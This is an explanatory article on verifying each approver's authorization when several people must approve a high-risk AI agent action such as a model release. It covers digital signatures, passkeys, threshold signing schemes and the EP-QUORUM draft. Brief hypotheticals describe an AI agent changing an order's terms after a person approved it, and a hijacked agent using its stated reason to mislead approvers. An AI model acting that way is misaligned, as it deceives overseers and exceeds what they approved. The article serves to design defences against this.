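# Verifying each person's approval when several people must authorize a high-risk AI action

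## What must be checked before several approvals count as one decision

Organisations sometimes allow an action only when several named people have each approved it. The best-known form is the two-person rule, which prevents any one person, however senior, from launching a nuclear weapon or moving a very large sum out of a treasury. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) applies the rule to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision and may hold credentials that let them take irreversible actions. It is an individual draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet and has not endorsed the draft.

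An action's approvers are the people who may approve or refuse it. A k-of-n quorum rule requires at least k of the n listed approvers to approve. Before an approval counts toward k, someone must establish that it came from the person named on it, that it refers to the action about to happen, and that nobody has withdrawn it.

### A release request from proposal to execution

In a hypothetical example, a developer has trained a model with strong hacking skills and restricts access to it. Its release committee has five members: the chair, the head of security, the head of safety research, the general counsel and an outside member. The developer may release the model to a group of forty companies only if three of the five approve.

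Real arrangements look broadly similar. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches outside customers. A Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

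In the invented committee the request passes through four pairs of hands:

1. The **proposer**, a release manager or an AI agent working for her, writes the request. It names the model file, the forty companies, the safeguards that stay switched on and the date on which access ends.
2. The **collector**, usually a workflow program, sends the request to the five members and gathers their replies.
3. Each **approver** reads the request and approves or refuses.
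4. The **executor**, here the deployment system that controls access to the model, receives the request with the replies, checks them, and either opens access or declines.

*counter-sign* (2026), another Internet-Draft, uses the same division of labour. An agent signs a statement of what it proposes to do, and one or more people sign their replies with keys that the coordinating service does not hold. Keeping the keys from the service matters because it handles every message and is best placed to forge one.

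Under a three-of-five rule, an attacker needs three approvals to force a release, and three members who refuse or don't respond can block one. In general, if k of n members must approve, it takes k approvals to force the action and n − k + 1 refusals or absences to block it. Moving to four-of-five would make a wrongful release harder, but two members on holiday could then delay a legitimate one.

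### Five questions to ask of each approval

For every reply that says "approved", the committee, or a regulator looking at its records later, needs answers to five questions:

1. Who gave it?
2. Was that person entitled to give it?
3. Which exact action does it cover?
4. Does it still stand?
5. Was it an informed and free decision?

Organisations often check only who approved an action and treat the rest as settled. *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, an opinion piece by the consultant Tsipursky, describes a hypothetical case. An agent asks a procurement employee to approve an order for machinery, and she passes a face scan and approves it. Two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, raises the quantity and changes the delivery address. The face scan correctly identified her, but she never approved the order the agent is about to place.

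Some existing login technology has the same gap. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), the draft that Schrock's quorum rules build on, points out that a website can require a fresh login before a sensitive operation and still have no lasting record of what the person approved. Permission systems that allow a program a range of actions do not produce a named person's signature on the specific action taken.

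*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) divides authorization similarly, but for the agent's authority rather than a person's approval. Its proposed properties include principal binding (who is acting), policy binding (under which rules), request binding (which action) and replay resistance (an old authorization cannot be reused). These roughly correspond to the questions of who, entitlement, action and standing. The work is a preliminary model with a proof of concept, so it is stronger evidence that the questions can be separated than that anyone has solved them together.

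### Hashes, key pairs, signatures and passkeys

Software can check most of this with a few standard tools.

A **hash** is a short, fixed-length fingerprint computed from a file or text of any length. The common hash function SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the release request gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash.

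A **key pair** consists of two linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key freely. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

A **digital signature** combines the two tools. The signer's device computes the hash of the message and transforms it with the private key; anyone with the public key can then check the result. If m is the release request and H(m) its hash, the device computes

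s = Sign(private key, H(m)),

and the executor later computes Verify(public key, H(m), s), which comes out as valid or invalid. A changed request has a different hash, so the old signature no longer fits. NIST's *Digital Signatures*, from the US standards agency, lists two assurances: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody altered it afterwards. Chen, Moody and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, add that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, because the signer cannot easily disown it. Specialists call this non-repudiation.

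These assurances apply directly to keys and only indirectly to people. The mathematics shows that somebody used a particular private key. The key is tied to the general counsel by a record in a register, which somebody had to enter in a step called enrolment. IEEE's *Digital signatures* therefore ties the strength of non-repudiation to how well an organisation manages its keys.

A **passkey** is a signing key held on a person's device, such as a phone or a small USB security key. Passkeys are based on the World Wide Web Consortium's *Web Authentication* (2026) standard, which became a full Recommendation in August 2026. At login, a website sends the device a random number, called a challenge. The owner makes a physical gesture, and the device signs a message that contains the challenge. An ordinary passkey can also sign an approval if the website sends the hash of a specific statement in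 place of the random number. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) uses this method for the limits a person sets on an agent, and Schrock uses it for each approval in a quorum.

Three details in the standard matter to a committee:

- The gesture may be a fingerprint or a PIN, or it may be a mere touch, which establishes only that somebody was there. Schrock's rules insist on the stronger check.
- Some passkeys synchronise across devices, so a copy on an old tablet can sign as well as the phone can. The device reports whether its key allows this, and a committee could decide to accept only keys that stay on one device.
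- W3C treats people who share a device as one user. If the chair's assistant knows the PIN, the assistant's signature and the chair's are identical.

### How far software can answer

The executor checks who gave each approval by verifying the signature against the public key on the register. It should also compare the keys with each other. Schrock requires this because someone might enrol one device under two names, and a check of names alone would then count one signer twice. A person who enrols two devices under two false identities will pass both checks. Only careful enrolment, such as checking identity papers in person, prevents that.

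**The executor must check that each person was entitled to approve.** This requires a list of who may approve this kind of action, which may be set by a law, a regulator's order or the company's charter. A valid signature from a real employee who is not on the list does not count, and neither does the proposer's approval of her own request. The list must reach the executor from an independent and trusted source. If it arrives in the same package as the approvals, whoever assembled the package can add any names they want.

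To check which action the approvals cover, the executor computes the hash of the request it is about to carry out and compares it with the hash that each member signed. This check, called action binding, protects only what the request contains. If the proposer leaves the list of companies out of the hashed text, somebody can add a forty-first company and every approval will still verify. Tsipursky would have an approval lapse when the terms change "materially", but any change to the hashed text changes the hash, so even a corrected typing error sends the request back to all five members. For a rare and serious action, that extra work seems worthwhile.

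A person's advance approval of a range of actions can also be mistaken for approval of one specific action. *Agent Authenticator* uses one marker for an agent acting within limits that a person signed earlier and another for a person's approval of the specific action. A release committee that wants three decisions on one model should accept only the second marker.

**Each approval must still be valid when the action is executed.** An approval can expire, the person who gave it can withdraw it, the company can cancel a lost key, or the approval may already have been used for an earlier release. Schrock allows 15 minutes by default between the first and last signatures, which suits an urgent change to a computer system, but a committee that reads safety reports over a week would have to set its own limit. The executor needs its own trusted clock, because whoever prepares an approval can backdate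 it, and comparing the times written in the approvals does not rule this out. It also needs a current register at the moment of execution, because re-checking stored signatures does not show whether a member's key or authority is still in force. The executor can take account of a withdrawal only after someone has recorded it, so it will go ahead if the general counsel changes her mind but only says so in conversation.

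A signature check cannot show whether an approval was informed and voluntary, and Schrock states explicitly that the proposed protocol does not prove either. The collector can provide some evidence by logging when each member received, first opened and approved the request. An approval ten seconds after opening a sixty-page safety report is good evidence that the member did not read it. A long interval is weaker evidence that the member did read it, because the document may have sat open on a screen. The collector could also falsify the log.

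The display members see is another weak point. In the W3C standard's example, the phone's prompt identifies the account and the website asking for the signature. But the collector prepares the page that shows the terms of the release, so a dishonest collector could display one set of terms and request a signature on another. Organisations can reduce the risk by showing the exact change and its consequences, as Tsipursky recommends, and by giving each member an easy way to refuse. In Schrock's drafts, a refusal is its own signed record and can never become an approval. The committee's rules should specify whether one refusal stops a release that three other members support.

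### Why the final tally is not enough

Suppose the collector reports four approvals and one refusal. The rule requires three approvals, so the release appears to have one more than it needs. The executor then checks the replies one at a time.

| Member | Collector's record | What the executor finds | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Approved | Signature, entitlement, action and standing all in order | Yes |
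| Head of security | Approved | Signature, entitlement, action and standing all in order | Yes |
| Head of safety research | Approved | Signature covers the hash of last week's version of the model | No |
| General counsel | Refused | Signed refusal | No |
| Outside member | Approved | Signed on Tuesday; term on the committee ended on Monday | No |

Two approvals remain, so the release must not go ahead. The collector could have honestly reported four approvals, since all four members did click "approve", but a count of clicks is useless for deciding whether to release the model.

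An executor that accepts the total without the replies has also changed the rule from three-of-five to one-of-one, because anyone who controls the collector can release the model by sending one false message. Some ordinary approval software works in a similar way. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes how approvals work in its workflow service, Step Functions. Reviewers do not typically contact the service themselves, but click in an approval app that holds the credentials. The workflow then depends on the app's report of what they decided. Schrock guards against this by requiring the executor to repeat all the checks itself, because the collector may not have made them honestly.

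If the release goes wrong, a regulator will also want to know which three people approved which version, and a total of three approvals doesn't record that. Similar caution applies to what a threshold signature proves, since it is a single signature produced jointly by several holders of parts of one key.

### Invalid and compromised approvals

The reply from the head of safety research is an **invalid approval**, meaning that it fails a check, in this case because it covers the wrong action. The mistake may be innocent, since she approved last week's version and nobody asked her again when the engineers changed it. The executor can discard the reply, tell her why and invite her to review the new version.

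A **compromised approval** passes every technical check but comes from theft, deception or coercion. Suppose a thief watched the head of security type her PIN, stole her phone, and approved the release in her name. Her row in the table would be the same as it is now. The theft would have to be discovered some other way, such as by her reporting the phone missing or a colleague calling her to confirm. Until then, non-repudiation works against her, because the signature is evidence that she approved.

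Because of the quorum, a thief with one phone still needs two more approvals, which the other members may refuse. That protection weakens in a common-cause failure, when one cause affects several members at once. If the collector sends all five members the same doctored summary of the safety tests, three honest members can validly approve a release that none of them would have supported if they had seen the real one. Schrock concedes that a quorum cannot defeat collusion among enough approvers or the coercion of all of them, and claims only that it leaves a signed record of who approved. The committee can make that record more useful by including the hash of the test summary in the request. Investigators could then tell which summary the signatures covered, though not what appeared on each member's screen.

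## Mathematical proofs on detecting and excluding an invalid partial response

In the release example, each committee member had her own key, and the executor checked her reply against it. Threshold cryptography replaces the separate keys with one private key that nobody holds in full. Each holder keeps a share of the key and uses that share to compute a partial response to the text to be signed. A program then combines enough partial responses into a single signature, which anyone can check against a single public key.

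A wrong partial response normally makes the combined signature invalid. For several schemes, cryptographers have found an equation that distinguishes wrong responses from right ones, and have worked out to what extent the other holders can continue without the one who sent the wrong response. Like an ordinary signature check, the equation cannot show whether the holder meant to approve.

### Dividing one key among several holders

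The usual method, Shamir secret sharing, dates from 1979. It uses the fact that two points fix a straight line and one point does not. To let any two of three members use a key, a dealer draws a random line whose height at x = 0 is the key, and gives the members its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3. For a general k-of-n rule the line becomes a curve,

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + …, up to the power k − 1,

where s is the key and the dealer picks the other coefficients at random. Member i receives f(i).

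In a toy example, keys and shares are whole numbers modulo 11, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. The dealer chooses the key 7 and the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. Member 1 receives 10, member 2 receives 2 (the remainder of 13) and member 3 receives 5 (the remainder of 16).

Member 1 knows only that the line has height 10 at x = 1. She can draw a line from there to any of the eleven possible keys, so she cannot work out from her share which one is right. Members 1 and 3 together could recover the key by multiplying each share by a number called a Lagrange coefficient and adding the results. Member i's coefficient is the product of j/(j − i) over the other members j who take part. That gives 3/2 for member 1 and −1/2 for member 3. Modulo 11, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. The coefficients are therefore 7 and 5, and 7 × 10 + 5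 × 5 = 95, which is 7 modulo 11, so the key is 7.

A careless or dishonest dealer could give member 3 a share of 6 instead of 5, and she would have no way to notice. Feldman's verifiable secret sharing lets her detect the error. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) includes it in the specification of the FROST scheme. For each coefficient of the curve, the dealer publishes a commitment, which is a fixed base g raised to that coefficient. In the toy example, g is 2 and the powers are taken modulo 23. These powers repeat after eleven steps, so exponents can stay modulo 11.

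The commitments are 2^7 mod 23 = 13 and 2^3 mod 23 = 8. Member 3 computes 13 × 8^3 mod 23 = 9 and compares it with 2 raised to her own share, also modulo 23. A share of 5 gives 9, so it passes. A share of 6 would give 18, and she would refuse it. Publishing the commitments is safe in practice because nobody can feasibly compute s from g^s in a group of realistic size, although anyone can do so in this toy group by trying eleven numbers.

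Everybody can use the same commitments to compute the group's public key, 13, and a public key for each share: 12, 4 and 9. These keys make it possible to check partial responses later. The members must first confirm that they all received the same commitments, and they must trust the dealer to delete the 7. They can avoid relying on a dealer by generating the shares jointly, a procedure called distributed key generation.

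### Signing without rebuilding the key

If members 1 and 3 pooled their shares, whoever combined them would learn the key and could sign anything afterwards. They can avoid this by applying the coefficients when they compute their responses.

A single signer using the Schnorr signature scheme picks a fresh secret random number r, called a nonce, and publishes the commitment R = g^r. A hash of R, the public key PK and the message gives a challenge c. The signer answers with

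z = r + c × s,

and anyone can check that g^z = R × PK^c. The nonce masks the key, since somebody who sees z but doesn't know r cannot solve for s. In the shared version each member uses her own nonce and her own share, with her coefficient λᵢ in front:

zᵢ = rᵢ + c × λᵢ × sᵢ.

Suppose members 1 and 3 sign and the challenge is 4. (A real scheme would compute it by hashing; here it is fixed for illustration.)

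| | Member 1 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 10 | 5 |
| Public key of the share | 12 | 9 |
| Coefficient | 7 | 5 |
| Nonce | 8 | 2 |
| Commitment to the nonce | 2^8, remainder 3 | 2^2 = 4 |
| Response | 8 + 4 × 7 × 10 = 288, remainder 2 | 2 + 4 × 5 × 5 = 102, remainder 3 |

The commitments multiply to 12 and the responses add up to 5. Anyone can verify the signature by checking that 2^5 and 12 × 13^4 leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 9, so the signature is valid, and the signers produced it without rebuilding the key.

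### Tracing a failure to one member

Suppose member 3 sends 6 instead of 3. The responses add up to 8, and 2^8 leaves a remainder of 3 where the check requires 9, so the combined signature is invalid. Nobody can tell from the total which response was wrong, because it would also have been 8 if member 3 had correctly sent 3 and member 1 had wrongly sent 5.

The public keys of the shares settle the matter. For each member, the program that gathers the responses checks that

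g^zᵢ = Rᵢ × PKᵢ^(c × λᵢ).

Member 1's response of 2 passes because 2^2 and 3 × 12^28 both equal 4 modulo 23. For member 3, the right-hand side is 4 × 9^20, which equals 8 modulo 23. Her correct response of 3 passes because 2^3 = 8, while a response of 6 fails because 2^6 equals 18 modulo 23.

Once the commitments and the challenge are fixed, exactly one of the eleven possible responses passes for each member, so a wrong response never passes. The same holds in a mathematical group of realistic size, with about 2^252 possible responses.

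A valid combined signature, however, does not show that every response was correct. If member 1 sent 4 and member 3 sent 1, the errors would cancel and the total would still be 5. This matters little for the signature, but it matters to anyone who wants a record of who contributed correctly, because checking only the total would not reveal the errors. FROST permits a program to check only the combined signature. Connolly and colleagues point out that checking it first takes less computation when that signature is valid, and they leave the individual checks for when it fails.

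### What FROST adds to the toy version

The toy scheme is unsafe as it stands, even with large numbers. A holder who takes part in many signing sessions at once can choose her commitments after seeing everyone else's and, with enough of them, piece together a forgery. FROST prevents this by tying each response to one session. Every holder prepares two nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends commitments to both, Dᵢ and Eᵢ, to a coordinator, the program that plays the collector's part. In a second round the coordinator sends out the message and the full list of commitments. Each holder hashes the group's public key, the message, that list and her own number into a binding factor ρᵢ, and responds with

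zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ × eᵢ + c × λᵢ × sᵢ.

The individual check becomes

g^zᵢ = Dᵢ × Eᵢ^ρᵢ × PKᵢ^(c × λᵢ).

A change to the message or to anybody's commitments changes the binding factors, so nobody can carry a response over into another session.

The equation reliably identifies the holder responsible for a bad response only if the coordinator uses the public keys it stored at set-up and the channel is authenticated. Without authentication, an outsider could send a bad response under a member's name. FROST also cannot identify a holder who sends nothing, so the surrounding application must detect missing responses.

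A dishonest coordinator can also make an honest member look guilty. Suppose it sends member 3 a slightly different text, for which the challenge is 6. She honestly answers 2 + 6 × 5 × 5 = 152, which leaves a remainder of 9. Her answer fails when it is checked against the original text, for which the challenge is 4, so she looks like the saboteur. An auditor would need signed copies of the messages sent in both directions to tell whether the member or the coordinator cheated.

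Like the collector in the release example, a dishonest coordinator could send holders a text they never meant to sign. Connolly and colleagues recommend that applications make holders check each message before responding. In a digital-currency system, for instance, a holder might confirm that a transaction is well formed and that the people concerned intended it.

### Checking and combining responses in threshold BLS

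BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, need neither nonces nor a challenge. The signer hashes the message to a group element H(m) and raises it to the private key, so the signature is σ = H(m)^s. Verification uses a pairing, a function e of two group elements that lets exponents move between them: e(a^x, b) = e(a, b^x). A signature is valid if

e(σ, g) = e(H(m), PK).

In the threshold version holder i sends σᵢ = H(m)^sᵢ. *DFINITY Technology Overview Series, Consensus System* (2018), which describes the design of a blockchain, applies the ordinary verification function to these partial responses as well. The share check is then the same equation with the share's public key in it:

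e(σᵢ, g) = e(H(m), PKᵢ).

Anyone with the public keys can check a partial response. *tBLS* (Bacho, Boldyreva and colleagues, 2026) describes partial signatures that each holder produces without exchanging messages with the others. *SBFT* (2018), a design for keeping copies of a ledger in agreement, uses BLS signatures partly because a program can check a batch of partial responses with little more computation than checking one.

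BLS handles an invalid response well because of the order of its steps. In *How to do threshold BLS the right way*, the program first finds enough valid partial responses and only then computes the Lagrange coefficients for the holders who sent them. It then raises each response to its coefficient and multiplies the results.

The toy group has no usable pairing, but it can show this combining step. Let H(m) be 3. The three members send 3^10, 3^2 and 3^5, which leave remainders 8, 9 and 13. With members 1 and 3, the coefficients are 7 and 5, and 8^7 × 13^5 leaves 2. If member 3's response turns out to be bad, the program uses member 2's instead, and member 1 doesn't have to respond again. The coefficients change to 2 and 10, and 8^2 × 9^10 also leaves 2, the correct signature 3^7.

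### Why FROST must start again when a signer is replaced

In FROST, each member's response includes a Lagrange coefficient that depends on who else is signing. Member 1's response of 2 was computed with the coefficient 7, which is correct only if she signs with member 3. If member 2 replaces member 3, member 1's coefficient becomes 2. The new member's commitments also change the combined commitment, which is hashed to produce the challenge, so the challenge changes too and member 1's old response can't be used.

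She also cannot answer again with the same nonce. In the toy scheme, even if the challenge stayed at 4, her second response would be 8 + 4 × 2 × 10 = 88, which is 0 modulo 11. Anyone who saw both responses could subtract the second from the first, cancelling the nonce and leaving 2 = 4 × (7 − 2) × s₁ modulo 11. The only solution is s₁ = 10, her secret share. FROST therefore requires holders to delete each nonce after using it, and a change of signer requires a new run from the first round.

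FROST therefore has identifiable abort for wrong responses but lacks robustness. A single wrong response makes a run fail, though the coordinator can identify the holder who sent it. Threshold BLS produces a signature as long as k honest holders respond and their messages arrive. Papers differ in how they use the word "robust". *SBFT* applies it to any scheme in which signers can efficiently filter out invalid responses. *LaTSEC* (Arzaki, Esgin and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for protocols that produce a signature directly whenever enough honest signers take part, and notes that identifiable abort also lets honest signers obtain a signature by excluding the culprit and trying again.

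The coordinator can exclude a holder who sends a wrong number and then retry. A silent holder is harder to handle, because the coordinator cannot tell whether she is slow, offline or stalling. *ROAST* discusses this problem in Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin in which 11 of 15 operators must sign each transfer out of the network. The paper proposes a wrapper that runs several FROST sessions at the same time.

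The coordinator keeps a list of free holders. Whenever the list reaches k names, the coordinator removes them and starts a session with those holders. Holders go back on the list as soon as they respond correctly. Those who stall or cheat stay off it, so each can spoil only one session. If at least k of the n holders are honest and willing, at most n − k can be disruptive, so at least one of the first n − k + 1 sessions will consist entirely of honest holders. A seven-of-thirteen rule therefore needs at most seven sessions, whereas preparing one for every possible group of seven would take 1,716. A three-of-five committee would need at most three.

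Ruffing and colleagues tested ROAST in a 67-of-100 arrangement with automated signers on different continents. Although 33 signers tried to block it, the honest 67 produced a signature within a few seconds. In a committee, ROAST does not distinguish a member who declines for good reasons from one who stalls out of malice, and it proceeds without her as long as enough others are willing.

### What the proofs assume

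The share checks rest on short algebra that a reader can verify. Unforgeability is harder to establish. For FROST the claim is that an attacker who controls the coordinator and up to k − 1 holders, and who can get the group to sign other texts of the attacker's choosing, still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. Connolly and colleagues rely on two published analyses for this and list the conditions:

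- The dealer, or the joint key generation, created and distributed the shares securely.
- Nobody can feasibly solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find s from g^s.
- The hash function behaves like a random oracle, an idealised function that returns an unpredictable value for each new input.

Nonces must also be random, and holders must never reuse one. The guarantee covers only forgery. A corrupt coordinator can still block every signature by not performing its role. To rule out such blocking, FROST assumes that the coordinator performs it.

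Proofs about BLS have similar conditions. *SBFT* explicitly assumes that no attacker can do better than the attacks known in 2018 on one hash function and one family of curves. Such a proof shows that a whole system is safe as long as a few problems that many people have tried and failed to solve remain hard, and a board that relies on the proof also relies on that assumption.

### Whether a combined signature reveals who signed

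A FROST signature looks exactly like one from a single ordinary signer. In the BLS example, members 1 and 3 produced the same signature, 2, as members 1 and 2, so nobody could tell from the signature which pair had signed. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, call such schemes private. They suit a company that divides a web server's key among several machines and wants to hide how many an attacker would have to break into.

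Boneh and Komlo contrast this with a bank where three of five executives must authorise a transfer. After a fraudulent transfer, the bank wants the signature to identify the three who approved it. With an accountable scheme, the signature identifies them, and one quorum cannot feasibly frame another.

Storing the partial responses from FROST would help a company against a lone saboteur but not against a dishonest quorum, because any k holders can reconstruct the whole curve and work out everyone else's share. For example, members 1 and 3 know that the line passes through 10 and 5, so they can work out that member 2 holds 2. They could then compute a response in his name that passes the individual check. The company would need separate evidence, such as his own signature on the message that carried the response, to tell whether he took part.

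Putting the signers' names into the signed text does not help either. Boneh, Partap and Rotem explain in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that a quorum could frame three other people by signing a text that names them.

The simplest accountable scheme is the one in the release example, where each member provides a separate signature. Bitcoin's multi-signature transactions work the same way. More signers means more signature data, which can be costly on a public ledger but hardly matters for a committee of five. Any accountable signature has to carry some extra information to identify who signed, but four bits are enough to distinguish the ten possible groups of three among five people. For a release committee that needs to know afterwards who approved, separate signatures seem the better choice unless the committee has a strong reason to hide its workings from outsiders.

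Boneh and Komlo offer such organisations a compromise called TAPS. The public learns neither the signers nor the threshold, but whoever holds a secret tracing key can identify the signers later. Li, Ding and colleagues object in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2024) that the design is centralised and assumes an honest combiner and tracer. A dishonest combiner mainly threatens secrecy. It could expose the signers, but Boneh and Komlo require that even an attacker who obtains the combiner's key cannot forge a signature or frame anyone. The tracer is a bigger worry, because the public depends on it to trace the signers and report them honestly. An organisation could reduce this risk by dividing the tracing key among several people.

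Sharing one key has an advantage against an attacker who steals shares gradually. An attacker who steals one share a week will have enough to sign after k weeks. The holders can prevent this by regularly refreshing their shares, which means jointly computing new ones for the same private key. The public key stays the same, and old shares do not combine with new ones. With separate signatures, replacing a member's key changes the list of public keys, and everyone who checks approvals needs the new list. Boneh and colleagues built the first accountable schemes that allow a refresh. Their most practical versions meet only the weaker of two definitions of accountability. That definition protects a member from false blame if the attacker never obtained any of her keys in any period and never got her to sign the disputed text.

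### LaTSEC and signatures that resist quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could break both FROST and BLS by solving the discrete logarithm problem. Lattice-based signatures rely on different problems, which cryptographers believe quantum computers could not solve efficiently. However, partial responses are harder to check in these schemes. A valid lattice signature must be "short", or made up of small numbers. Shamir shares can take any value in a large range and the Lagrange coefficients may also be large, so a partial response is neither short nor safe to reveal. Many designers hide each response by adding a one-time mask, and the masks cancel out when the responses are added together. Nobody can then check a single response directly, so it is hard to identify who sent an invalid one.

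Earlier schemes worked around this problem in three ways. In some, every holder attaches a proof to her messages. The proof takes up 852 kilobytes per holder in one design and about 3 megabytes in another. One scheme runs a further protocol after a failure. Others give each holder many short sub-shares and a public key for each sub-share.

Arzaki and colleagues give each holder a single short share. With a public matrix A in the role of the base g, holder i has a share sᵢ and a public "abort key" tᵢ = A × sᵢ. She commits to wᵢ = A × rᵢ for a short random rᵢ, and responds to the challenge with zᵢ = c × sᵢ + rᵢ. Anyone can then check that

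A × zᵢ − c × tᵢ = wᵢ

and that zᵢ is short enough. A failed check identifies the signer, with no further messages.

Arzaki and colleagues report proofs of three properties: honest signing works, a culprit can be identified when a session fails, and a small enough group of corrupt holders cannot forge a signature. The proofs assume that two standard lattice problems are hard and that a trusted dealer hands out the shares. They treat the hash function as a random oracle that the attacker can make only non-quantum queries to. They cover only static corruption, in which the attacker chooses the victims before the protocol starts. The work is new, and other cryptographers have had little time to check it.

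With 60 holders, each one stores about 14.3 KiB and has a 24 KiB abort key. The same paper estimates that a rival design called Hermine would need at least 699 KiB per holder, though that figure extrapolates well beyond the 16 holders covered by Hermine's published parameters. In a prototype, checking one response took 1.3 milliseconds. The drawback is a larger signature, up to 42.6 KiB compared with 64 bytes for a common version of FROST.

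**LaTSEC's thresholds do not match an ordinary quorum rule.** With 60 holders, the proof rules out forgery by up to six corrupt holders, while the protocol requires at least 46 to sign. In tests, a random group of 46 could sign at least 99% of the time. The protocol enforces this minimum on signing sessions, but Arzaki and colleagues warn that it does not limit which coalitions could reconstruct the key. A board that adopted LaTSEC as a 46-of-60 rule would have no guarantee against seven colluding holders, let alone 45. The published settings are for 40 and 60 holders, so a committee of five could not use them unchanged.

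### Where NIST's call for threshold schemes stands

NIST is collecting designs of this kind through a public call. Brandao and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, plan a period of public analysis followed by a report on what the submitted schemes can do. The report may include recommendations for later work, but the call does not commit NIST to producing a standard.

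By 20 November 2026 the teams had finished three rounds of previews, in which they described what they intended to submit. NIST lists 60 preview write-ups: 26 from the first round, 10 from the second and 24 from the third. FROST and tBLS entered in the first round, and LaTSEC in the third. FROST is in the class for methods NIST already specifies, because some versions produce signatures that existing standard software can check. tBLS and LaTSEC are in the class for methods NIST does not specify.

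Full submissions come next, and each must contain a technical specification, open-source code, a report on experiments and notes on patents. NIST had said it would confirm the deadlines after the third round of talks, which ended on 13 October, but its page still listed no deadlines on 20 November.

While the call was still a draft, Brandao (2025) said in *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call* that teams must prove security against corrupt holders who depart from the protocol. Teams must also argue, but need not prove, that their scheme withstands an attacker who chooses which holders to corrupt as the protocol runs. If the final rules keep that requirement, the LaTSEC team will need such an argument in addition to its proof for static corruption. The public analysis has not begun, so a scheme's place on the list means only that its team has presented a preview.

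## Protocols that check each person's approval

In threshold signing, a verifier can identify a wrong partial response by checking one equation. A person's approval requires more checks, because its validity also depends on facts outside the signature, such as whether the person still sits on the committee or has reported their phone stolen.

EP-QUORUM sets out such a list in detail. The current version, draft 04, is an individual Internet-Draft that Schrock posted on 6 September 2026 for EMILIA Protocol, Inc. It is not an IETF standard, and it expires on 10 March 2027 unless Schrock replaces it. EP-QUORUM covers the group's decision and takes the procedure for each member's signature from a companion draft, Schrock's *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (2026).

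In this example, a committee of five (Ana, Ben, Chen, Dara and Eli) requires three approvals to release a model. On Friday, Ben approved the release of version 1. Engineers then repaired a faulty safeguard, and on Monday Dara proposed releasing version 2. Members may not approve their own proposals, so the three approvals must come from the other four. Two refusals or absences are therefore enough to block the release, instead of the usual three.

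### Enrolment

Before any request, each member creates a key pair and the organisation enters the public key in a directory. In Schrock's design, each entry lists the member's identifier and roles, the public key with its start and expiry dates, and how the member stores the private key. Schrock recommends a passkey on the member's own device, which is more secure than a key in ordinary software. In some older systems, the company that runs the approval service holds the keys and signs for members after they log in. Schrock treats such a signature only as the company's statement that the member approved.

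The directory needs as much protection as the keys. A dishonest approval service can't forge Eli's signature, but if it can edit the directory, it can add its own key under Eli's name and sign with that. The organisation must therefore sign the directory with a key that the service does not hold. If the service adds the entries, an administrator at the organisation or a quorum of members already in the directory must countersign each one.

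### Request and display

The collector prepares a short text, called an authorization context, for each eligible member to sign. It contains hashes of the request and the committee's rules, the identifiers of the member and the proposer, the executor's address, an expiry time and two random numbers. The first random number is unique to the member and lets the executor recognise an approval it has already received. The second is the same for all approvals in one attempt.

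The shared number stops a collector from combining approvals from two failed attempts. Suppose only Ana and Chen approve a release, so the request fails. Dara submits the same text again, and this time only Eli approves. A dishonest collector could present the three signatures as a quorum that neither attempt reached. The executor rejects them because the shared numbers differ. The executor, or a service it trusts, must issue the number, because a collector that chose the number could reuse it.

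According to Schrock, the gravest risk in the protocol is that a member signs one action while believing it to be another. The member's signing program must build its display from the same bytes it hashes, never from a separate description. For high-value actions, the committee's rules must also contain the display template, so that the hash of the rules covers the layout. Above a level the organisation chooses, the member must see the main terms on a second screen that the approval service does not control. For example, a release committee could have the executor send the version number and the names of the companies straight to each member's phone, though a member may still fail to read them.

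An AI agent that makes a proposal may attach a reason of up to 280 characters. An attacker who has hijacked the agent could use that space to mislead the members, so the signing program must show the reason as plain text and label it as unverified. Every member must also receive the same reason. Otherwise a collector could send Ana a reason saying that the safety team is satisfied and send Chen one saying that a customer is about to leave, and both signatures would verify. Checking software written before this rule does not compare the reasons.

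### Signing an action with a passkey

Ana's signing program computes two hashes, one inside the other:

a = H(request)

h = H(a, hash of the rules, member, expiry time, random numbers, …)

Her device signs h in place of the usual random challenge, along with the website's address, a counter and a flag recording that it checked her fingerprint or PIN. Because a is part of h, her signature covers the request as well as the rules and the expiry time. A look-alike website cannot use her key because, as *Agent Authenticator* explains, the browser, not the user, supplies the address, and a key created for one site does not work for another.

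Each member goes through this procedure separately, and EP-QUORUM has no batch signature for a whole committee. Refusals are final, so Dara must make a new request if a member who refused changes her mind. Schrock lets the executor treat a signed refusal as evidence against the action but does not specify how much weight it carries against three approvals.

### Admission by the collector

When a signature arrives, the collector checks it before adding it to the set. It confirms that the rules are well formed, the hash matches the current request, the member is on the list and has not already approved, the approval falls within the time limit, and the signature is valid. If the rules require a fixed order, it checks that too. Ben's approval fails because it covers version 1, so the collector must leave it out.

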